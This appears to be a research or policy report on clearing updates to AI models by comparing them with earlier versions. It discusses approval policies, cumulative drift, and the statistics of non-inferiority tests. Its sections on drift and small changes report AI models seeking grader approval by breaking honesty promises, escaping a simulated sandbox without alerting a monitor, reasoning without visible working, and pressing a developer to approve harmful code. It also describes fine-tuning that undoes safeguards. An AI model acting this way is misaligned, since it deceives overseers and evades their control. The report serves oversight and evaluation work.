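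All the counts cover the same window. In each case, the policy limits the ratio of the expected numerator to the expected denominator, so each new benchmark increases the company's allowance for further tests. Feng and colleagues put benchmarks in the denominator because a company could inflate a count of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each an acceptable change from the other.

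### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of 5 points on both measures. The table gives sensitivity in three of the settings; specificity followed almost the same pattern.

| Policy | Compares a proposal with | Slow decline: final score | Rise, then swings: final score | Large improvements: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Approves no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
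| Blind | Nothing; approves everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | First approved version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | Current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Limit on Bad Approval Count | Every earlier approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Limit on the two ratios | Earlier approved versions and benchmarks | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the slow decline, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, as in the example above. Over 200 time steps, the Reset policy approved about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by 7.3 points, more than the 5-point margin for each update. The two policies with error limits approved about one update each, and performance ended within about a point of where it began.

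The ranking of the simple policies reversed when proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. After the early gains, almost any proposal beat the first version, so the Baseline policy approved about 42 updates, good and bad. The Reset policy approved fewer than three and kept nearly all the progress.

Error limits lowered average sensitivity when the updates were good, because approval took longer. If the maker offered an improvement of 4 points on both measures at every step, average sensitivity over the run was almost 2 points lower under the limit on bad approvals than under Reset. The loss was smaller when the maker retrained the same model on a growing body of data. Every policy that allowed updates then finished with sensitivity between 95 and 96 percent, since even under a slow policy an update could be approved once the improvement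 was large enough to detect.

These simulations show that comparing each new version only with the last can cause serious decline, but they provide little evidence of how often it would. Feng and colleagues designed the first two settings to provoke errors. They also assumed a steady supply of patients whose true diagnoses become known, while evaluators of frontier models have no comparable supply of cases for rare harms such as weapons misuse.

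### What each choice of reference costs

If each update were compared with the fully assessed original, the model in the opening example could never fall below 96 percent. The first update, at 96 percent, would pass, and the second, at 95 percent, would fail.

The same rule lets a developer lose safety gains made after the original version. Suppose better safeguards raise the refusal rate to 99.5 percent. A later version at 96 percent would still pass the comparison with the original, although it answers eight times as many hazardous requests as the version it replaces. Adding a comparison with the immediate predecessor would prevent that sudden drop but not a gradual one, because successive versions at 98.5, 97.5 and 96.5 percent would each pass both comparisons.

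For dangerous capabilities, the main drawback of a fixed reference is how soon it requires more work. Suppose a model's score on a test of hazardous biology rises by 2 percent with each update, and the regulator caps the rise at 5 percent. Compared with the original, the score is up 2 percent after the first update, 4.04 percent after the second and 6.12 percent after the third, which breaches the cap. If each update is compared only with its predecessor, none ever breaches the cap, though after twelve updates the score is 27 percent higher than the original. A developer that released monthly under the fixed-reference rule would need a full assessment every third update, or four a year. That is expensive, but a regulator would want to find a cumulative rise in dangerous capability.

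Requiring each version to pass against every approved version before it preserves gains, because a version at 96 percent fails against the earlier one at 99.5. The requirement can also prevent the developer from correcting mistakes. If the stricter safeguards had mostly turned away legitimate researchers, the developer could not relax them without failing the comparison.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, proposes a partial version of the fixed reference for drug trials. It recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials, so that researchers notice small losses between generations. AI developers are well placed to do something similar, because they can store the reference model's weights and run it beside the new version on current tests. A newly discovered jailbreak or a better testing method then affects both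 scores.

### When the conditions change

The error limits hold only if the relative merits of the versions stay roughly constant. Feng, Emerson and Simon also simulated a case in which every proposal was worse than the current version on average, but scores rose and fell over time, so a bad proposal could look better for a while. The policy that limits the Bad Approval Count then averaged 68.7 percent sensitivity, compared with 71.2 percent for never updating. They concluded that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices in performance, and suggested that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and leave the approvals in between to the policy.

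Keeping the original version can also be unsafe, because unaltered software can become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method that adjusts how cautiously it approves updates. It starts with a family of approval strategies, from sceptical to optimistic, and gives more weight to those that have done well as data accumulate. It can also have the software abstain from a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss *δ*. Feng proved that the average loss never exceeds *δ* + *ε*, where *ε* is the margin, as long as conditions change by no more than a set amount between periods. If abstaining counted as a loss of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the margin were 0.05, the average loss would stay at or below 0.25 however bad the proposed updates were.

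For a general-purpose model, abstaining might mean refusing a task or passing it to a person. But the guarantee would be hard to carry over. It covers an average, which can look acceptable even if one release does great harm. The method also needs a sample of correctly labelled cases in every period, and attackers adapt to new safeguards, possibly faster than the proof allows.

### Do AI versions drift in one direction?

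The worst-case arithmetic matters most if successive updates push a model in the same direction. Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that they can. In this stage of training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training reinforces those that score well. A model may learn to pursue the grader's approval at the expense of what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency at successive stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model.

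They trained two copies of the model from each stage on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A model that ignores the grader should behave much the same in both cases or side with the leadership. At an early stage, the copy that learned the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40 percent of the time, and the other copy broke it 24 percent of the time. At a late stage, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78.

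Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 coding evaluations, where the invented documents concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

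This is good evidence that more of the same training can push a propensity steadily in one direction. It is limited evidence about chains of releases, because it comes from a single run whose stages were internal snapshots without safety training. It would apply most directly to a developer that made each release by extending the same reinforcement learning run. Safety training before release might reverse the shift or only hide it. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model that pursues the grader's approval may score highly on tests of good behaviour. If so, two versions could get the same scores even though the later one pursued that approval more strongly.

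Monitorability is the extent to which overseers can catch a model when it does something undesirable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties it depends on across successive generations of models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

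One such property is a model's need to write out its reasoning, which overseers can read. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The institute also had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The newest model in the study scored 32 percent, so the rate did not rise with every new model. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, which the 45 percent figure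 excludes, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all its runs. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

There is some reason to expect the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research in which better pretraining improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could make models better at controlling what they wrote. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the methods developers use to make models more capable tend to improve them too.

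The institute's results cannot show that small, individually acceptable steps accumulated, because they cover models from several developers and the jump from 6 minutes to 40 would fail any sensible margin if the comparison included that measure. But they cast doubt on the assumption that a test's error rate stays constant along a chain. If later versions are better at hiding what they do, evaluators will wrongly pass more of them. If the false-approval rate rises from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in twenty comparisons rises from 64 to 88 percent.

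Other properties have improved. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Behaviour may also have improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an institute test in which Mythos 5 pressed a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree on whether the cause is better training or awareness of being tested.

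A series of versions can therefore get safer on one measure and less safe on another, and a rule like Feng and colleagues' definition of an acceptable update would let that continue. For example, each version could resist jailbreaks slightly better than the last but be slightly harder to monitor. Every version would pass the comparison with its predecessor, while the total loss of monitorability grew by up to the permitted margin with each release.

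## Can a small change to a model sharply alter its behaviour?

Drift is slow only if each update changes a model's behaviour a little. The FDA relies on a similar assumption when it asks for more evidence the more a device differs from its predicate. This assumption often fails for language models. Researchers have undone a model's safety training with ten examples, and a few lines in a system prompt led a public chatbot to produce Nazi slogans. The size of a change can also be measured by the amount of training data, the distance the weights move or the number of words in an instruction, and these measures can disagree.

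### Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples in safety training, yet after these ten the model complied with almost any harmful instruction. Widely used training sets with no harmful content also weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, though by less. This second result matters more for clearance, because no developer would submit a sabotaged model.

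Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, and the amount of damage depends on which examples the developer uses. Researchers usually measure this damage by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with sets of 100 harmless examples. A random set produced a success rate of 13 percent, and a set chosen by a method that predicts damage produced one above 70 percent. *DataShield* (2026) ranked ordinary training examples in a similar way. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples with the worst scores weakened the models' safeguards, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the best scores made the models safer than before. A rule based on the number of examples would treat these two updates the same.

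Safeguards also seem to break more easily than other abilities. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) applied 100 harmless examples to two versions of Llama 3 that had previously resisted every attack. The attack success rate rose from zero to 86 percent in one version and to 60 percent in the other, which had received more safety training. Two unrelated abilities declined far less, so a developer who checked only whether the model still worked would have seen little wrong.

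Some of this variation may be noise. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. This makes any single score less reliable, but it offers a regulator little reassurance, because it also means that two nearly identical updates can get different results.

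### Narrow training with broad effects

A reviewer who learns that a developer has fine-tuned a model knows to test its refusals. Emergent misalignment is harder to anticipate, because training on one narrow task changes behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

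In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect and also found it in fields other than code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded incorrect answers, even though a grader's score carries far less information than a written example.

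Misalignment does not rise in proportion to the amount of bad training data. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that were incorrect. Mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only at three-quarters. At 5 percent, the model still scored zero on the misalignment test, but an internal feature that the researchers had linked to misbehaviour was already more active. A series of releases, each trained on slightly more bad data than the last, could therefore pass several comparisons with no measured change and then fail abruptly.

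Later work has made the finding look less robust. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter open model with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. About 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to reverse it, much as Wang and colleagues had realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 samples of secure code. But the sound answers were longer than the risky ones, and the rapid reversal largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

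Rao and colleagues also found that a standard jailbreak test gave no strong sign of the misalignment. Their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but responded to harmful requests much as they had before. A reviewer who compared only refusal rates could clear a version with this fault.

### Why narrow training spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to internal features that many behaviours share. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features (2.1 million in this case), to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", had a particularly strong effect and was most active on text by morally dubious characters. The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when they artificially increased this feature, and the misaligned models misbehaved less when they reduced it. In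 their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Training it on bad answers in one field then strengthens the kind of character who would give them, along with that character's other habits.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For 12 combinations of model and training set, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Models that were only prompted to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Putting the same content in a different format, such as writing medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

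They also tested whether models trained on different kinds of bad data share one internal direction for misalignment, as earlier researchers had proposed. In one model family, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even when separately trained models share a direction, different internal components may produce it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, partly agree with Li and colleagues, since they too could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

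If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could estimate from the training data where a fine-tuned model is likely to misbehave. But if shared features are the main cause, the model could misbehave in situations very different from anything in the data. Under both explanations, the content of the examples matters more than their number.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization can sharply lower a model's refusal rate, even though it involves no new training goal and changes each weight only slightly. People who compress a model to run on a laptop often check only its text quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough, using 51 combinations of six small models and various number formats. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed within two points of the original's or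 improved. Seven of the nine used one of two methods that store each weight in 4 bits. Formats with roughly 5 bits or more per weight changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that compression shifted safety behaviour in both directions. One test supplied the opening words of a compliant reply to a harmful request and recorded whether the model continued it. The other used jailbreak prompts and let the model write its reply from the start. Of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, a different one changed significantly in each test, and the third did not change significantly in either. The table gives the change in percentage points from the uncompressed original.

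| Compressed copy | Qwen2.5-3B: continues a harmful reply | Llama-3.2-3B: fulfils a jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | −0.7 | −16.0 |

The default 4-bit copy of Qwen was therefore less safe, while the Llama copy was more cautious and also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. An automated judge produced these figures. Based on human labels, Qwen's shift was about 19 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. MXFP4 damaged the models' predictions of ordinary text more than any other copy in the table, but it barely changed Qwen's rate.

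Kaya then separated the size of the rounding error from its pattern. Random errors of the same size moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated effect. Half the real error still lowered the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama fulfilled by 5.8 points, although it hardly changed Llama's predictions of ordinary text. The direction of the shift depended on the pattern of the errors, not on their size alone.

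Earlier research that Kaya cites suggests why refusals are so sensitive. The first few words of a model's reply largely determine whether it refuses, and a single direction in the model's internal activity strongly influences the outcome. A small shift in that activity can therefore reverse a borderline refusal and change the rest of the reply. But movement along that direction did not predict which of Kaya's compressed copies would behave differently.

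The two studies found opposite effects on the same Llama model. Kadadekar's two 4-bit copies refused harmful requests 21 and 23 points less often, while Kaya's default copy complied with fewer jailbreaks. The studies used different compression methods and prompts, so both results may be right. A reviewer told only that the developer had moved to 4 bits could not have predicted either result.

### Updates that went wrong in public

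On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

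The update did well in automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI set their doubts aside because the other results were good. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

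OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the earlier version the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not drawn attention to it. A rule exempting changes that the developer considered minor would probably have exempted this update.

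A change far smaller than a round of training caused the fault in xAI's chatbot Grok. On the night of 7 July 2025, a code update added a set of outdated instructions to the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Over the next 16 hours, until xAI suspended it, the chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, sometimes without provocation. In an explanation reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said it had experimented with the instructions and blamed three of them, which told Grok not to worry about offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

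That diagnosis comes from xAI alone. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on 8 July that the company had also recently told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Either way, the cause was a change of instructions, so comparing the weights would have found no difference.

A model's outputs can also change when its weights and instructions stay the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded the answers of several Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, a wrong setting that corrupted text on one type of chip, and a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program for the hardware. In its incident log, *Model output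 quality* (2025), Anthropic dates one of the Sonnet 4 faults from 5 August to 4 September and says that detailed reports from users helped it find the bugs. The published accounts describe lower quality, not greater danger, but a safety filter that runs on the same systems could fail in the same way, and an assessment of the model's weights would not reveal it.

### Thinking time, tools and hidden abilities

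A single setting often controls how much compute a model uses at inference. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had found that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, though most kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

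Later that month Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction after four days. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the missed warnings partly to narrow tests and to staff using different builds from the public. This small change had only a small effect, but the initial tests still missed it. But a developer can raise reasoning effort as easily as lower it, and the model might then perform dangerous tasks that it had failed at the setting used for its assessment.

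Tools expand what a model can reach, as when Mythos 5 contacted a real developer during the UK AI Security Institute's test. They also bring outside text, such as retrieved documents and tool results, into the model's context, the material it uses to answer. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment can arise from text in the context, with no change to the weights. However, the way the text is framed affects whether misbehaviour spreads.

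Training can also bring out an ability that a model already has but rarely shows. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained just 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 8 billion parameters. The model then scored 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Twenty-six bytes cannot hold much mathematics, so the training must mostly have drawn on what the model had already learned. Only reinforcement learning worked with so few numbers, and training on written examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. If evaluators do not bring out a model's best performance, a later update that looks trivial may reveal abilities they missed.

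### Changes that made little difference

Many updates barely change a model's behaviour. Kaya's 8-bit copies produced different text from the originals for most prompts. The automated judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but these changes cancelled out, so the overall rates barely moved. Wang and colleagues found no emergent misalignment after training on thousands of correct answers. Kaya also cites earlier work showing that random changes to the weights, up to a certain size, leave a model's average safety intact.

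Failures get more study than successes, so they seem more common than they are. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) started with about 2,700 public variants of four small models, narrowed them by hand to a group that included deliberately unsafe ones, and acknowledges that this sample is biased. Companies likewise write long explanations when an update fails, not when it works. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account deals with what went wrong in one of them.

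Much of the laboratory evidence on emergent misalignment comes from training data that researchers deliberately made wrong. When Wang and colleagues used natural human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The quantization studies used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may be more robust. The research therefore shows that small changes can sharply alter a model's behaviour, but not how often this happens with updates that a careful developer would release.

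### Size as a proxy for risk

A limit on the size of a change can work if someone first proves which changes are harmless. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, start from a model with weights *θ* and compute a surrounding region *T* in which every possible set of weights meets a stated standard:

E[*φ*(*θ*′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ *δ* for every *θ*′ in *T*

Here *φ* is a measure of error on an input *x* with correct answer *y*, E is the average over all such cases, and *δ* is the highest average error allowed. If an update would take the weights outside *T*, the method moves them back inside. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. When there are several standards, the developer keeps the weights where their regions overlap.

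The region can allow some weights to move further than others, so it is more informative than a single limit on distance. But the guarantee covers only the stated property, and it holds only with high probability when it is based on a finite sample of test cases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as image recognition and hate speech detection, where a correct answer is easy to define. To use the method, a frontier developer would need an equally precise measure of whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

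A new pretraining run is a good reason for a full assessment. Without proof that small updates have only small effects on behaviour, testing shouldn't be skipped just because an update is small. Training on ten examples or adding three lines of instructions takes almost no computing power, so a trigger based on compute alone would miss these changes. Reviewers would learn more from a description of what changed, including the content of any new training data.

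The sharpest changes affected safeguards and propensities. When a tiny update raised a capability, the model probably had most of it already. A regulator could therefore let a developer reuse the reference model's capability results after a small change, provided the original evaluators tested that model without safeguards and elicited its best performance. Results on refusals and general behaviour are much less likely to carry over, so the developer would have to repeat those tests even after a minor update.

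## How could a developer show that two versions are equivalent?

To clear a new version by comparison, a developer has to show that any real difference from the reference model is smaller than a margin set in advance. This requires a different statistical test from the usual one and often far more data than developers publish.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to 4 of 200 dangerous prompts and the new version to 8 of 200. The rate has doubled from 2 to 4 percent, but the increase is not statistically significant on a standard test (*p* is about 0.24). The 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.3, so a serious deterioration remains possible. If finding no significant difference were enough to pass, developers would also have a reason to run fewer prompts, because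 small samples make real differences harder to detect.

Many published comparisons are too small to settle whether two versions are equivalent. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 public comparisons between a model and a compressed copy, each on one task. In the older group, 69 percent could show neither a difference nor equivalence within two percentage points, and in the newer group 78 percent could show neither. Singh also checked 16 published claims that compression did little or no harm to a model's performance, and none defined in advance how large a loss would count as negligible.

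With enough data, a test can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant gaps between the two languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, which is within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Write *p*ₒ for the reference model's true harmful-response rate, *p*ₙ for the new version's, *d* for the difference *p*ₙ − *p*ₒ, and *m* for the margin. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new version is unacceptably worse, and the developer needs data strong enough to reject that assumption:

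H₀: *d* ≥ *m*, against H₁: *d* < *m*

With *n* independent trials of each version, the developer rejects H₀ if

*d̂* + *z*₁₋α × SE < *m*, where SE = √[(*p̂*ₒ(1 − *p̂*ₒ) + *p̂*ₙ(1 − *p̂*ₙ)) ÷ *n*]

The hats mark observed values. The error level α is the chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin, and *z*₁₋α is the matching cut-off on the normal curve, 1.96 when α is 2.5 percent. To pass, the new version needs the top of its confidence interval to lie below the margin. In the example above, the top is at 5.3 points, so the new version fails if the margin is one point.

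An equivalence test limits movement in both directions. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), has two starting assumptions, and the developer must reject both:

H₀₁: *d* ≤ −*m*, and H₀₂: *d* ≥ *m*

Running two tests does not double the chance of a wrong pass. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains that a version passes only if both tests reject, and the chance of both rejecting cannot be higher than the chance for each test individually.

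A non-inferiority test suits most safety measures, because a drop in harmful answers is acceptable. An equivalence test is better when a change in either direction would be a problem. A new version that refuses more borderline biology questions, for example, may be turning away legitimate researchers.

The choice of margin can decide the result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to compare its eight top-scoring models, because the next group scored 30 to 48 points lower. A fixed margin like this makes no sense for rare harms. A one-point margin lets a rate of 2 percent rise by half, but it lets a rate of 0.01 percent rise about a hundredfold. Feng and colleagues suggest that the margin could depend on the reference model's own performance.

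A developer can also report the tightest margin its data support and let the regulator set the limit. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, took this approach. If a new version's harmful-response rate is 0.4 points higher than the reference model's, with a standard error of 0.2, the tightest margin at the 5 percent level is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.2, or about 0.73 points.

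### How many trials it takes

If both versions have the same true rate *p*, a non-inferiority test needs this many trials of each:

*n* = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Here β is the chance of failing a version that is just as safe, and 1 − β is the test's power. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5 percent and 90 percent power, the first factor is (1.96 + 1.28)², or about 10.5. For a harmful-response rate of 2 percent and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is 10.5 × 0.0392 ÷ 0.0001, or about 4,100.

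| True harmful-response rate | Margin | Independent trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 point | 4,100 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 16,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 21,000 |
| 0.01% (one in 10,000) | 0.01 points | 210,000 |

If the reference model gave 82 harmful answers in 4,100 trials, the new version would pass with up to 97. A version that was a full percentage point worse would have a 1 in 40 chance of passing, though such errors would add up over a long series of versions. To show equivalence in both directions with the same power, the developer would need about 5,100 trials in the first row and 260,000 in the last.

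The number of trials needed also depends on how much safer or less safe the new version really is. If its true rate is half a point higher than the old version's, which is still within the one-point margin, the developer needs about 18,500 trials of each version for the same chance of passing. If the rate is half a point lower, about 1,600 of each are enough.

If neither version fails in testing, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on each version's failure rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. A single failure raises the limit to about 0.16 percent. But clean results from both versions don't show that they are equally safe. If the reference model's true rate is 0.01 percent,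 the new version's could be nearly ten times as high.

### Paired benchmarks and flipped answers

Running both versions on the same prompts reduces the number needed, because only the prompts on which they disagree add uncertainty. Singh replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula with *p*d, the share of items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong:

*n* = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² × *p*d ÷ *m*²

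If two versions disagreed on 1 percent of dangerous prompts, the 4,100 trials in the table would drop to about 1,050.

For a two-point margin on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Singh calculates that a paired comparison needs 2,164 questions and an unpaired one 7,727, with 5 percent error and 80 percent power. He presents these as counts for the two-sided test, but the formula gives 80 percent power in only one direction. An 80 percent chance of passing in both directions takes about 1.4 times as many questions, or about 3,000 for the paired comparison. The number needed depends more on how often the two versions disagree than on how hard the questions are. GPQA, a much harder science test, needs only about a third as many questions as MMLU, because compressed copies typically disagreed with their originals on 4.8 percent of GPQA questions and 14 percent of MMLU questions.

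Disagreements can also cancel out in the overall score. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the compressed copy had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17 percent of answers went from right to wrong and another 17 percent from wrong to right.

Some changes in a model's answers are due to chance, since it can answer the same question differently on each run. To separate these from real changes, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 public benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 points and the shift was statistically significant. Across the upgrades, average scores changed by −4.1 to +7.3 points, while 12 to 24 percent of questions changed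 reliably. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the procedure produced essentially no false changes. On the hard mathematics set, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 overall but did reliably worse on 6 percent of the problems.

Developers that run each question only once will miss many of the differences between two versions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two small versions of Meta's Llama on 2,000 questions, running each question ten times on each model. A single run missed 42 percent of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the questions it flagged had not reliably changed. The newer Llama scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it got worse on more physics questions than it improved on.

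These experiments counted correct answers to exam questions, not harmful behaviour. But the same cancelling could occur in safety tests. A new version might refuse fewer weapons requests and more fraud requests, leaving its overall refusal rate unchanged. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines a measure that would help, the negative flip rate, which is the share of questions the old version got right that the new one gets wrong. A regulator could apply it to refusals by limiting the share of dangerous requests that the reference model refused and the new version answers. The regulator could also set a separate margin for each type of harm, but ten types at 4,100 trials each would mean 41,000 trials per version. Neither rule would catch a new kind of misbehaviour that no prompt in the set brings out.

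### Tests on output distributions

A different kind of test checks whether a model has changed at all. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and almost any change to the weights shifts these probabilities slightly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which an auditor repeatedly sends a model the letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. The auditor repeats this later and checks whether the averages from the two rounds differ by more than they would if the samples were regrouped at random.

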